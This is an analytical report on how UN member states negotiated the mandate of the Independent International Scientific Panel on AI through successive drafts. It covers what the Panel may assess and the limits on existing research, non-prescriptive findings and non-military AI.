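# What the UN scientific panel on AI may assess: opportunities, harms, frontier risks and the military exclusion

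## The panel and the negotiation that set its mandate

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a United Nations body of 40 experts that assesses research on artificial intelligence and reports on it every year. UN member states decided to create it in September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future. They left the Panel's terms of reference to a later negotiation, which ended on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

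The experts serve three-year terms in their personal capacity, so no member speaks for a government. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, they began work in February 2026 and on 3 March elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### What the Panel produces

The Panel must produce one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning useful to policymakers without telling them which policy to adopt. It may also write thematic briefs, shorter reports on a single subject, when it thinks one necessary. Both the report and the briefs synthesise and analyse existing research. The mandate does not require the Panel to run experiments or test AI systems itself.

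How the briefs relate to the report is a little unclear. The UN General Assembly adopted wording that describes the assessments as one annual report "including thematic briefs", which suggests that a brief is a chapter or an annex. On the Panel's website, the United Nations writes that the Panel "may also prepare" briefs, which suggests that they are separate publications. If the Panel can publish a brief in any month, it can respond to a new development within weeks; otherwise, the subject has to wait for the next annual report.

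The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which meets for up to two days each year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Up to twice a year, the Panel's co-chairs also brief the plenary of the General Assembly and hear states' views. The resolution contains no step at which governments approve the Panel's text, and the UN says on the Panel's website that the findings need no UN approval. The Panel cannot set rules or standards. The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026 and had a preliminary report from the Panel to consider. The Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027 and may then reconsider the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue.

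### How the Assembly makes a text

In a negotiation like this one, two ambassadors serve as co-facilitators, who chair the meetings and write the drafts. In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, appointed Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

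Co-facilitators first collect views and then write a complete text, the zero draft. Delegations propose edits to it in meetings called readings. The co-facilitators then issue a revised draft, Rev 1, and the round begins again. In a letter of 4 June 2025, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said they had built Rev 2 from edits that member states had proposed, adding their own "bridging proposals" where states diverged. Negotiating groups wrote bridging proposals too. The Group of 77 (2025), the bloc of developing countries that negotiates at the UN together with China, recalled at adoption that it had offered them throughout, with Kenya negotiating on its behalf. A new phrase in a draft may therefore come from one state, a bloc or the two ambassadors co-facilitating the talks, and the published drafts do not mark which.

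When the co-facilitators think a text is close enough to agreement, they can put it under a silence procedure, which means circulating it with a deadline for objections. If no delegation objects in time, the text passes. An objection "breaks silence" and usually reopens negotiations. A text that passes silence becomes a resolution only when the Assembly adopts it in plenary. In a more recent and typical case, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a draft on Indigenous Peoples' participation in UN meetings had passed silence and would go to a plenary meeting on 31 August.

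In plenary, the General Assembly can adopt a text by consensus, without a vote, if no state asks for one. States may still dislike parts of the text. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Assembly adopted the AI resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, while at the same meeting the United States requested a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it. After adopting a text by consensus, states can still put their reading of it on record. Iraq did so for the Group of 77 and China, and Denmark for the European Union.

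### From first consultation to adoption

The dates up to 17 July in the table come from the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, the official page on the process.

| Date (2025) | Step | Meetings on it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | First informal consultation with member states | |
| 18 and 19 February | Consultation with stakeholders, then a second one with member states | |
| 28 February | Elements Paper, an outline of what the talks had produced so far | One, on 14 March |
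| 19 March | Zero draft, the first full text | Five readings, 1 April to 12 May; information session for stakeholders on 2 April |
| 15 May | Rev 1 | Three readings, 20 to 28 May |
| 4 June | Rev 2 | One consultation, 11 June |
| 24 June | Rev 3 | None on the UN's list |
| 17 July | Rev 4, under silence until 18 July | None on the UN's list |
| 1 August | Rev 5 (date taken from the file name) | |
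| 18 August | The Assembly's President submits the final draft, A/79/L.118 | |
| 26 August | Adoption without a vote | |

The first document in the series is the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), in which the co-facilitators gathered points from the January and February consultations. They warned that these points were not necessarily proposed wording for a resolution, so a phrase that appears there but not in later documents may never have been draft language.

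The Panel's planned outputs shrank somewhat between the Elements Paper and the June drafts. The Elements Paper called for assessments "at least once per year", along with specialised briefs, and for publication in all six official UN languages. Rev 2, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), provided for a single annual report that included the briefs, plus one update a year to the Assembly, and no longer provided for publication in the six languages. Rev 3 changed the frequency of the updates to "up to twice per year", and in Rev 4 the co-facilitators specified that the Panel's co-chairs would take part in the update sessions. The Panel's 40 members and three-year terms were settled by Rev 1, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) from CADE, a civil-society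 project on digital governance.

Most of the negotiation took place in private. The UN lists twelve meetings with member states and two with stakeholders, its term for companies, academics, campaigners and other non-governmental participants. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) also counts two invitations to outsiders in eight months, "for a couple of hours each time". *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) is more favorable to the outcome but also describes civil society's role as limited. Manger works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, though she wrote in a personal capacity.

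The remaining sources for reconstructing the bargaining are the drafts, the covering letters, organisations' written submissions and the speeches at adoption. Researchers can usually use them to date a change to within a few weeks, but can rarely identify the state that wanted it, and the changed wording alone is weak evidence of that state's reason.

### What happened to the silence on Rev 4

The co-facilitators said in their June letter that they planned to start a silence procedure "shortly" after the consultation of 11 June. Instead they issued Rev 3, and they did not circulate Rev 4, the "final draft", until 17 July (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). They placed it under silence until 1 p.m. New York time the next day, which gave delegations about a day to object.

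The UN's list of dates ends with the release of Rev 4 and does not record whether any delegation objected. However, the page for the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), dated 19 August, includes an attachment labelled "rev5" with the date code 250801, or 1 August. The resolution that the Assembly adopted also differs in substance from Rev 4. A text that passes silence would normally go to the plenary unchanged, so the likeliest explanation is that at least one delegation broke silence. The co-facilitators could also have reopened the text for some other reason, and the public documents identify no objector.

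The resolution differs substantively from Rev 4 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) in two places: paragraph 3, on how the UN picks the Panel's members, and paragraph 8, on what should follow from the Dialogue. In *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), CADE calls the change to paragraph 8 the most significant since Rev 4.

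Paragraph 8 had been changing for weeks. In Rev 2 the follow-up was a chapter on AI governance within the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. In Rev 3 it was a separate resolution on AI governance, which CADE describes as contentious in the negotiations. In Rev 4 it became a declaration that states would negotiate among themselves. The adopted version is milder still: the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations "to agree on common understandings". The Group of 77's list of priorities at adoption included both subjects that changed, "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and participation in nominations, which shows that the group cared about these paragraphs. The list doesn't show who objected in July, and other delegations may have cared just as much, possibly wanting the opposite.

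Apart from small points of style, Rev 4 and the resolution have the same scope clause, paragraph 1(a), which sets out what the Panel assesses and in what form, and the same limit to non-military AI. If any state tried to reopen either provision after 17 July, the attempt did not change the substance of the text.

### Preamble and operative paragraphs

The weight of a sentence in a UN resolution depends partly on whether it is in the preamble or the operative paragraphs. The preamble comes first, and its paragraphs open with participles such as "Recalling". The Assembly uses them to cite earlier resolutions, state principles and give its reason for acting. It then acts through the numbered operative paragraphs. Resolution 79/325 has only two preamble paragraphs and twelve operative ones.

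The opening verb of an operative paragraph shows how far the Assembly went. The Assembly uses "Establishes" to create the Panel and the Dialogue, "Requests" to give the Secretary-General a task, and "Encourages" where states and donors remain free not to act. In Rev 3 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), paragraph 9 opened with "decides" and provided that the work of the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" to cooperation on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure. In Rev 4 the co-facilitators changed these to "stresses" and "will contribute". CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) treats the new wording as stronger. It is weaker by the usual conventions of UN drafting, because "decides" with "shall" creates a duty, while "stresses" with "will" expresses an expectation.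 But the new paragraph refers expressly to informing and improving capacity-building, so CADE's reading has some merit as to content.

The panel's scope clause is in the operative text, but the limit to non-military AI (called the military exclusion in this report) is in the preamble, an unusual place to restrict what a body may do.

### Terms that recur

Four terms recur in arguments about the Panel's scope, but the UN General Assembly's resolution uses only the last.

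- General-purpose AI means systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so.
- Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so last year's frontier system may not be one today.
- Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, through misuse of AI, its failure, or loss of human control over it.
- Capacity-building is help for countries to acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

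The resolution has no definition of artificial intelligence itself either. The Panel has to decide what counts.

### Four disputes over scope

The broadest disagreement is about how to balance development and risk. For the Group of 77, capacity-building came "first and foremost", and its statement at adoption focused on better public services, health and education, and on the danger that poorer countries will fall further behind. A Panel that followed these priorities would spend much of its report on who has access to AI and what they can do with it, leaving fewer pages and experts for assessing hazards.

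Present harms raise a separate problem, because people who agree that the Panel should study risk can still disagree about which risks. Rahimi-Midani reports that ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, warned that inclusion in the Panel and the Dialogue could be merely symbolic unless the UN explicitly anchored both in human rights and gender equity. The resolution lists human rights as a subject for the Dialogue, but the clause on the Panel has only the general words "opportunities, risks and impacts".

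Those same general words have to cover frontier AI and the catastrophes it might cause. The UN's Elements Paper had included assessments of AI capabilities, "horizon scanning" of where the technology was heading, and early warnings about fast-moving developments. The resolution contains none of these phrases, but the UN's website still describes the Panel as an early-warning system. A yearly synthesis of existing research may not be able to do that job, given how quickly the most capable systems change.

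Military use is the only subject that states expressly excluded from the panel's mandate. The exclusion is much harder to apply than to state, because the same model can find flaws in software or recognise objects in satellite images for a hospital, a relief agency or an army.

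## The wording of the mandate, from first draft to adoption

Three of these four disputes concern the scope clause. In the version the General Assembly adopted, the Panel issues "evidence-based scientific assessments" that synthesise and analyse "existing research related to the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence". The rest of the clause covers the report's form and adds guiding principles such as independence and scientific rigour.

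The starting point was the Global Digital Compact, in which states had agreed on "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" that would draw on existing initiatives and research networks. The co-facilitators repeated this wording in the United Nations' Elements Paper and added substantially to it. By mid-May 2025 they had removed most of the additions.

### The clause in eight texts

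The zero draft row below uses the text that the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation, copied beside its comments. The Rev 1 row follows CADE's summary of that draft.

| Text | What the Panel assesses | How, and in what form |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Impact, risk and opportunity | Evidence-based assessments, drawing on existing initiatives and research networks |
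| Elements Paper, 28 February 2025 | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks; where the technology is heading; gaps in capacity-building | Regular assessments, horizon scanning, early warnings, "targeted research" on the gaps |
| Zero draft, 19 March | "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts"; capacity-building gaps; "model biases" | Evidence-based assessments; "timely and adaptive outputs" that address rapid advances; an annual report on research trends |
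| Rev 1, 15 May | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Timely and responsive assessments, including an annual policy-relevant report on existing research; thematic briefs |
| Rev 2, 4 June | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Assessments of existing research, amounting to one annual report, now "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive"; guiding principles |
| Rev 3, 24 June | Opportunities, risks and impacts | As in Rev 2, with "evidence-based" added |
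| Rev 4, 17 July | Opportunities, risks and impacts | As in Rev 3 |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Opportunities, risks and impacts | As in Rev 3 |

The largest cut to the mandate came between the zero draft and Rev 1, an eight-week period in which delegations held five readings. Rev 1 dropped "capabilities", "model biases", the capacity-building gaps and the reference to rapid advances, and added the limit to existing research.

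Rev 2 tightened the wording further. In CADE's summary of Rev 1, the Panel issues assessments "including" an annual report, and the words about existing research apply only to that report, so the Panel could perhaps have issued other assessments on a different basis. In the United Nations text of Rev 2, those words apply to all the assessments, which together make up the one report. This difference may partly come from CADE's paraphrasing, but Rev 2 did drop the promise that the outputs would be "timely and responsive".

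The zero draft called for timely outputs on a fast-moving field. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a set of recommendations written largely at Oxford, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) argued that this set the Panel apart from most scientific panels, which work on slower science. The adopted clause sets an annual deadline but does not otherwise mention speed.

The co-facilitators also added the word "non-prescriptive" and the guiding principles in Rev 2. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* treats "non-prescriptive" as a clarification, which seems about right, since a body that summarises research was not an obvious source of policy advice to begin with. The word still gave states a basis for objecting if the Panel prescribed policy.

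Rev 2 met opposition for other reasons. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary published on 17 June by the campaign group Global Partners Digital, reported that the G77 and China could not support the draft and wanted arrangements that put support for developing countries first. A week later the co-facilitators issued Rev 3. They had rewritten much of the text, but their only change to the scope clause was to restore "evidence-based", which had been in the Compact and the zero draft but not in Rev 2.

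How much the phrase matters depends on how it is interpreted. Morse and colleagues took its use in the zero draft to mean that the Panel's work should be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden", which is a lot to infer from one adjective. Rev 2 already required "scientific" assessments and listed scientific credibility and rigour among the principles, so a Panel working under it would probably have written much the same report.

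Some of the deleted material reappeared elsewhere in the resolution. In CADE's summary of Rev 1, the Dialogue already has the job of identifying capacity gaps. In Rev 3 the co-facilitators expanded on that topic and added paragraph 9, on capacity-building. That paragraph said loosely that the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute with" UN agencies to cooperation on capacity-building, including through "conducting research, mapping and analysis", so the Panel might have claimed a share of the research. The adopted version clearly assigns the research to the agencies, which take the Panel's contributions into consideration. The "targeted research on capacity-building gaps" from the Elements Paper therefore survives in some form, but as the agencies' work. Early warnings and horizon scanning do not reappear, which matters mainly to people worried about severe risks.

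### Opportunities, risks and impacts

The resolution neither defines nor ranks the three nouns, but their everyday meanings are clear enough to work with, and one example is enough to distinguish them.

The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), by the expert group that preceded the Panel, lists diagnostic tools for eye disease and cancer among AI's opportunities because they help doctors detect illness sooner. An opportunity is only a possible benefit. For example, some AI tools examine photographs of the back of the eye for signs of disease. A rural clinic with no eye specialist could use such a tool to decide which patients to send to a hospital in the city, but only if it has a camera, reliable electricity and a hospital within reach that can treat them.

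A risk is a possible harm, which researchers usually weigh by how likely it is and how bad it would be. A medical AI tool may do badly on patients who differ from those in its training data. Nurses may trust it even when it contradicts what they see, or lose the skill of checking it. These are examples of bias, inaccuracy, excessive trust and de-skilling, which the UN AI Advisory Body names as general risks of AI.

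An impact is an effect, good or bad, that has happened or is happening. Suppose the clinic has used the tool for two years. Doctors now catch more disease early, the wait at the city hospital has grown by a month, and the tool has missed more cases among older patients than among younger ones. Beforehand, the early diagnoses were an opportunity and the missed cases were a risk, but people may not have thought of the longer wait as either, which is a good reason to have a separate word for impacts.

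The distinction between opportunities, risks and impacts affects what evidence the Panel can use. It can assess opportunities and risks from laboratory tests, small trials and forecasts before a system is in wide use. To assess impacts, it needs records of actual use, which researchers take time to collect and publish. A report confined to existing research will therefore tend to be more out of date on impacts than on opportunities or risks.

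The boundary between risks and impacts is less clear than the eye clinic example suggests. In the Compact, "impact" qualifies "assessments", and an impact assessment is often a study done before a project goes ahead. In that sense, an impact can lie in the future, so the word overlaps with "risk". Experts also classify the same subject differently. The UN AI Advisory Body listed the displacement of workers under risks. Morse and colleagues, who wanted four working groups, assigned changes in the labour market to the group on impacts, but then described those changes as systemic risks. The clause includes both risks and impacts, so it covers job losses either way, but the classification affects how the Panel divides up chapters and experts.

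Morse and colleagues proposed that a working group on capabilities and risks should produce an agreed definition of risk, broad enough to include malicious use, malfunction and loss of control, and suggest thresholds for judging how serious a risk is. States did not write the four proposed groups or this task into the resolution, but they let the Panel create working groups as needed, so it could decide to adopt the idea itself.

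The word "capabilities", which was dropped during drafting, means what a system can do. If the eye tool correctly flags 90 of 100 diseased eyes in a test, that is a capability. It produces no benefit or harm until someone uses the tool, but it is evidence about both, and it is hard to see how the Panel could assess either without it. DSIT's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), which Bengio chaired before he became co-chair of the Panel, synthesized existing research on "capabilities and risks". The Panel also seems to have read its mandate as allowing it to assess capabilities. UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the July 2026 report as an assessment of capabilities as well as opportunities and risks. The deletion means that the Panel may assess capabilities but does not have to,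 which matters most for frontier systems whose dangers have not yet shown up in use.

The order of the nouns is weak evidence of their priority. "Impact" came first in the Compact and "opportunities" has come first since the zero draft, but under the resolution the order has no significance, and the Panel decides how many pages to give each topic.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticizes this discretion, arguing that decisions about what counts as an opportunity or a risk always reflect political assumptions, and that the Panel's commitment to weigh evidence without undue optimism or pessimism does not remove them. This is hard to dispute when it comes to the choice of subjects. Data can show how often the eye tool misses disease in older patients, but not whether the Panel should give those patients much more space than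 the hospital queue. The criticism applies less to the findings themselves, since the miss rate is the same whatever the politics of the person who calculates it.

### What "existing research" allows

Synthesising research means combining many studies into an account of what they jointly show. Analysing it means examining the studies themselves, including their methods and why they disagree. Neither involves making new observations, so the natural reading of the clause is that the Panel may not run experiments, test AI models or pay others to do so.

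Other parts of the United Nations resolution fit this reading. Candidates for the Panel commit to "meeting, drafting and reviewing", which are the tasks involved in writing a literature review. Secretariat support must come from existing UN resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions. Testing models would require engineers, computing power and agreements with the companies that own the models, and the resolution provides for none of these.

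Even on the natural reading, the clause is not quite a prohibition. It describes what the assessments consist of, and nothing in the resolution forbids the Panel to do anything else. One could also cite the drafting history, since "targeted research" appears in the Elements Paper but in no later version of the clause. However, that paper was not a draft of the resolution.

The word "existing" is also broader than "peer-reviewed" or "published". Preprints can count, and so can government test results or the documents that companies release with their models, if the Panel finds them credible. The Panel may also "consult informally with external experts", some of whom will know of unreleased results. It could hardly base a finding on a result that no reader can check and still claim scientific credibility and rigour, but it could use these conversations to decide what to look for in the literature.

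It can be hard to tell where analysis ends and new research begins. Suppose twelve hospitals have each published a trial of the eye tool, each too small to show whether the tool does worse on patients over 70. The Panel pools the results and finds that it does. The finding is in one sense new, because none of the twelve papers contains it, but the evidence is old and pooling it is a standard way of analysing research. If "analysing" did not cover this case, it would add very little to "synthesising".

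Asking the hospitals for unreleased patient records is harder to justify, because no one has done research on those records and the Panel would be the first. Asking the hospitals to try the tool on new patients is new research under any reading of the mandate.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI models, raise the same problem. The Panel can compare published scores or recalculate them to correct an error. But if a company released a model on Monday, the strict reading would bar the Panel from running a public benchmark on it on Tuesday, even though that would be cheap and useful, because the test would produce a new result. A member could still run the benchmark in her own laboratory and publish the score under her own name, since members serve in their personal capacity and the clause governs only the Panel's assessments. The Panel could then cite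 her score. Her colleagues should probably judge how good the test was, and the resolution's rule on disclosing professional interests would be relevant.

A survey would also fall outside the adopted mandate. If the Panel asked all 193 member states how much computing power they have, it would be collecting new data. Under the zero draft, the Panel could have justified this as "identifying capacity building gaps". Under the adopted text, it would be better for a UN agency to run the survey and for the Panel to analyse the answers.

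The Panel can report that research is missing. For example, it can say that no independent group has tested a particular tool on children, because that is a statement about the existing literature. The statement may well prompt someone to do the test without the Panel commissioning it.

### The business submissions

At least two industry bodies explicitly asked for this limit in their comments on the zero draft. The ICC proposed "a clear reference" to the Panel distilling existing scientific knowledge rather than conducting new research. It thought the zero draft's phrase "undertaking analysis" needed to be more specific, and said it was concerned about duplication. It also asked how the Panel would avoid reaching conclusions that conflict with those of other scientific bodies, such as the panel that advises the European Union's AI Office.

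CCIA, a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, proposed adding "building on existing research" to the paragraph on the Panel's task and a near-identical phrase to the paragraph on its annual report (CCIA, 2025). It also proposed changing the Panel's task from providing "assessments", as in the zero draft, to the vaguer one of promoting scientific "understanding" of AI.

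Two months after the zero draft, Rev 1 limited the Panel's work to existing research. Industry may have influenced this, but the public record does not show that it did. The idea could also have come from earlier texts. The Compact had already referred to existing initiatives and research networks, and the zero draft had described the annual report as "synthesizing key AI research trends". A diplomat who wanted to keep the Panel cheap, or to make the zero draft's two paragraphs consistent with each other, could have arrived at the same phrase.

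The evidence that the ICC influenced the clause is mixed. The federation asked what "model biases" meant, and the phrase, which belongs to the argument over present harms, was removed. But the ICC also asked for attention to intellectual property and wanted the clause to name as sources for the Panel the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The adopted clause mentions none of these. The ICC's comments also contain no objection to "capabilities", which was removed in the same revision, so its submission cannot account for the whole cut.

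There was little public protest. In its June commentary, Global Partners Digital criticized Rev 2 over appointments, the shrinking role for outside groups, weak links to the UN's human rights bodies and the restriction to non-military AI, but did not mention existing research.

Limiting the Panel to existing research is reasonable, because reviewing other people's work costs less than running a laboratory and nobody can accuse the Panel of favouring its own experiments. But the Panel then knows only what others have chosen to study and disclose. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) pointed out before the UN talks began that an assessment that relies on peer-reviewed work misses the unpublished information that companies hold about their newest systems. Because "existing research" is wider than peer-reviewed research, the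 Panel can find some of this information in preprints and company documents, but not results that a company keeps to itself. It also cannot fill the gap where few researchers have studied a subject, as may be true of how AI tools perform in poor rural clinics.

### What "non-prescriptive" rules out

The same evidence can support both a prescriptive sentence and a policy-relevant one. A prescriptive sentence states what a government should do, such as "Health ministries should require an independent test before hospitals buy this tool." A policy-relevant sentence provides information the ministry can use to decide, such as "In published trials, tools that had passed an independent test missed fewer cases than tools that had not."

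The split between science and policy predates the resolution. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of the UN's advisory body, placed its proposal for a scientific panel under the heading "common understanding" and its proposal for a policy dialogue under "common ground". Under the resolution, the Panel likewise supplies findings, and governments discuss at the Dialogue what to do about them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, probably the best-known scientific panel in the UN system, has long described its work in almost the same terms, as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive.

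Ranking policies by their measured effect is a good test of the rule. If trials showed that missed cases fall from 10 per 1,000 patients to 4 when a doctor rechecks every scan, but only to 6 when each tool is tested before sale, the Panel could say that rechecking does better on missed cases. If rechecking also doubled the wait for a result and testing before sale did not, the Panel could say that testing does better on waiting time. Both rankings would be findings within the mandate.

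An overall ranking, however, requires a judgment about how many weeks of waiting are as bad as one missed case, which no trial can determine. If the Panel makes that judgment and publishes a single list from best to worst, it has recommended the policy at the top, even if it never uses the word "should". It would do better to publish both sets of figures and let each government apply its own weights.

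Conditional advice works on the same principle. "If a ministry wants the fewest missed cases, the trials favour rechecking" is acceptable because the ministry still chooses the goal. But when nobody could reject the goal, the advice is conditional only in its grammar, as in "If governments want to avoid disaster, they must do the following."

The Panel may also report that a safeguard does not work, and as a scientific body it should. Suppose a company builds a filter to stop its chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, and in published tests users get past it in 40 of 100 attempts. The Panel can report the figure and conclude that the filter does not reliably stop determined users. It has to specify the test, since a filter that fails to stop experts may stop everyone else. The conclusion is not prescriptive, even if the company's home government dislikes it or other governments act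 on it. The Panel would break the rule against prescription if it added that companies should not release models protected only by this filter.

The two limits restrict the Panel most when they apply together. If nobody has published a test of the filter, the Panel cannot run its own and can only report that the evidence is missing. This may usually be the case for models released a few weeks before the report. Readers would then have to avoid taking "no published evidence of failure" as a sign that the safeguard works.

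Thresholds are a harder case. Morse and colleagues wanted a working group to suggest them for both capabilities and risk. If the Panel calls a diagnostic tool "high-error" when it misses more than 5 per cent of cases, it is adopting a convention for describing evidence, as scientists often do, but if it says that regulators should ban such tools, it is making policy. A legislator can still copy the Panel's descriptive threshold into a law without asking the Panel. A cautious Panel would explain why it chose 5 per cent and show how the results change at 3 or 10.

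The ICC wanted the Panel confined to existing research, but it also suggested that the Panel identify "proposed solutions". The Panel can list the solutions that others have put forward and set out the evidence for each without choosing among them.

In its account of the preliminary report, the UN Innovation Network describes the Panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". "Non-political" is stronger than anything in the resolution, in which the Assembly asked only that the report be non-prescriptive. The Assembly did not ask the Panel to avoid findings with political consequences, such as a finding that a widely sold safeguard fails.

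Nobody outside the Panel has the job of deciding when it has strayed into advice. Morse and colleagues had suggested giving governments some control over the text through an advisory council of 40 member states. Any member could have added a dissenting footnote, and two-thirds could have changed the wording of the annual report. The Assembly adopted no such arrangement. A state that thinks the Panel has strayed into advice can complain when the co-chairs appear before the Assembly, or press for tighter wording at the review in 2027.

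## Development benefits and the balance with risk

Developing countries pushed hardest on how the Panel should divide its yearly report between AI's benefits and its dangers. According to Global Partners Digital, the Group of 77 and China could not support Rev 2 in June 2025 and wanted arrangements that prioritized helping developing countries shape their own AI policies, laws and regulations.

This paraphrase comes from a campaign group that disliked parts of the bloc's position, and the Group of 77 does not seem to have published a June statement of its own. The closest substitute is Iran's statement at the adoption in August, recorded in a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). Iran's delegate regretted that the priorities in a letter from the Group of 77 and China had gone largely unheeded. The delegate named four: a plenary through which governments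 would engage with the Panel, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for people from developing countries.

Iran's letter is undated, so it may not be what Global Partners Digital was referring to. If it is, only the fellowships were development help, and the rest concerned how much control governments would have. In that case, the refusal in June may have been at least as much about who would run the Panel as about what it would study.

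### What the Group of 77 asked for

The Group of 77's earlier public statements take a more mixed position than "development first". In January 2025 it wanted the Panel to inform states so that they could "take advantage of the opportunities of AI" for sustainable development. In February it proposed five themes for the Panel under opportunities, two under governance and one under risks, "potential risks of emerging systems".

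The list is less lopsided than the count makes it look, because the labels are a bit misleading. Two of the five "opportunities" were surveying what AI can currently do and identifying emerging trends and breakthroughs, which even a body that existed only to warn about dangerous systems would need to do. The other three were the interoperability of AI systems, efforts to close digital divides, and AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals on poverty, health, education and other areas that UN members set for 2030. The bloc also wanted the Panel to address risk. In the same statement, it said it expected annual reports on "AI capabilities, risks, and policy gaps", a list that leaves out benefits.

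Two other requests mattered more for development. The bloc wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly for developing countries. In March the Group of 77 also asked that the Panel promote capacity-building through fellowships or training, citing the scholarship programme of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a precedent. It added that the Panel and the Dialogue should keep their focus "in the area of sustainable development".

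The resolution includes neither request. The Panel is limited to existing research, so it cannot commission studies. The closest thing to a fellowship is in paragraph 11, which encourages donors to offer travel support so that people from developing countries can take part. Losing the commissioned studies probably hurts developing countries more than losing the fellowships, because the Panel can point out a lack of research on poor countries but cannot correct it.

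The bloc also wanted government representatives to make up the Panel's plenary, with independent scientists in working groups beneath it. Most UN members are developing countries, so this would have given them a strong say in how the Panel divided its attention. Under the resolution, the Panel's 40 experts make that decision instead.

### The case for putting development first

The argument starts from what most countries lack. In its January 2025 statement, the Group of 77 named gaps in digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills, especially in the least developed countries. A year later it also called for cooperation on affordable financing, technology transfer and access to data. The resolution mentions the need to build capacity in high-performance computing.

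No delegation disputed any of this at the adoption or when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The implications for a scientific body are less clear. A ministry that lacks computers already knows this, and a report cannot provide them. But the ministry could learn from a report how much computing power a particular use really needs, or how other countries have managed with less.

The next step in the argument is that missing out on AI is itself a harm. At adoption, the Group of 77 said AI's benefits depend on governance that ensures equitable access and keeps existing technological divides from widening. Suppose an app identifies crop disease from a photograph and saves a tenth of the harvest. Farmers in a country where the app fails, because nobody trained it on local crops, lose that tenth every year. It makes little difference to them whether they lost it because they had no good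 tool or because a bad one made mistakes. Trade makes the claim stronger. If farmers across the border have the app and sell more cheaply, the farmers without it may earn less than they did before the app existed, which is a harm on almost any definition.

The harm of missing out on AI's benefits is hard to measure. The Panel would have to estimate what a country would have gained with the electricity, training and data it lacks, and people who sell or promote AI have good reason to produce a high estimate.

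The last step, that a body focused on risk would serve the states that build AI, is harder to find in the public statements, though some governments came close to it. At adoption, Iran blamed the digital divide partly on restrictions on data flows and on "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN phrase for sanctions, and Russia objected to unilateral measures that hold back technological development. *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment* (Zhang, 2025) reported that China's ambassador Fu Cong spoke in May 2025 of protecting developing countries' rights "to develop and utilize AI on an equal footing". These remarks suggest a worry that if a UN panel declares a technology dangerous, the countries that have it will gain a respectable reason to withhold it, and the countries without it will lose the most.

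The United States, which calls itself the global leader in AI, did not want a UN risk assessment and later voted against the Panel's membership. Countries that buy AI from abroad are the least able to test it, so they may have the most to gain from an outside account of its faults. The Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports a similar point from Secretary-General António Guterres, who says that independent science lets states take part on an equal footing whatever their technological capacity.

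A narrower version of the worry is more convincing. The Panel could write mainly about risks that concern the governments of AI-producing countries, and say little about how an imported AI tool fails in a hospital in Malawi. It could correct this by choosing better which risks to cover, without writing less about risk.

### The case for putting risk first

No government argued in either plenary debate that the Panel should concentrate on risk. Spain came closest on the day of adoption, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the Panel's assessments would help countries "anticipate emerging challenges".

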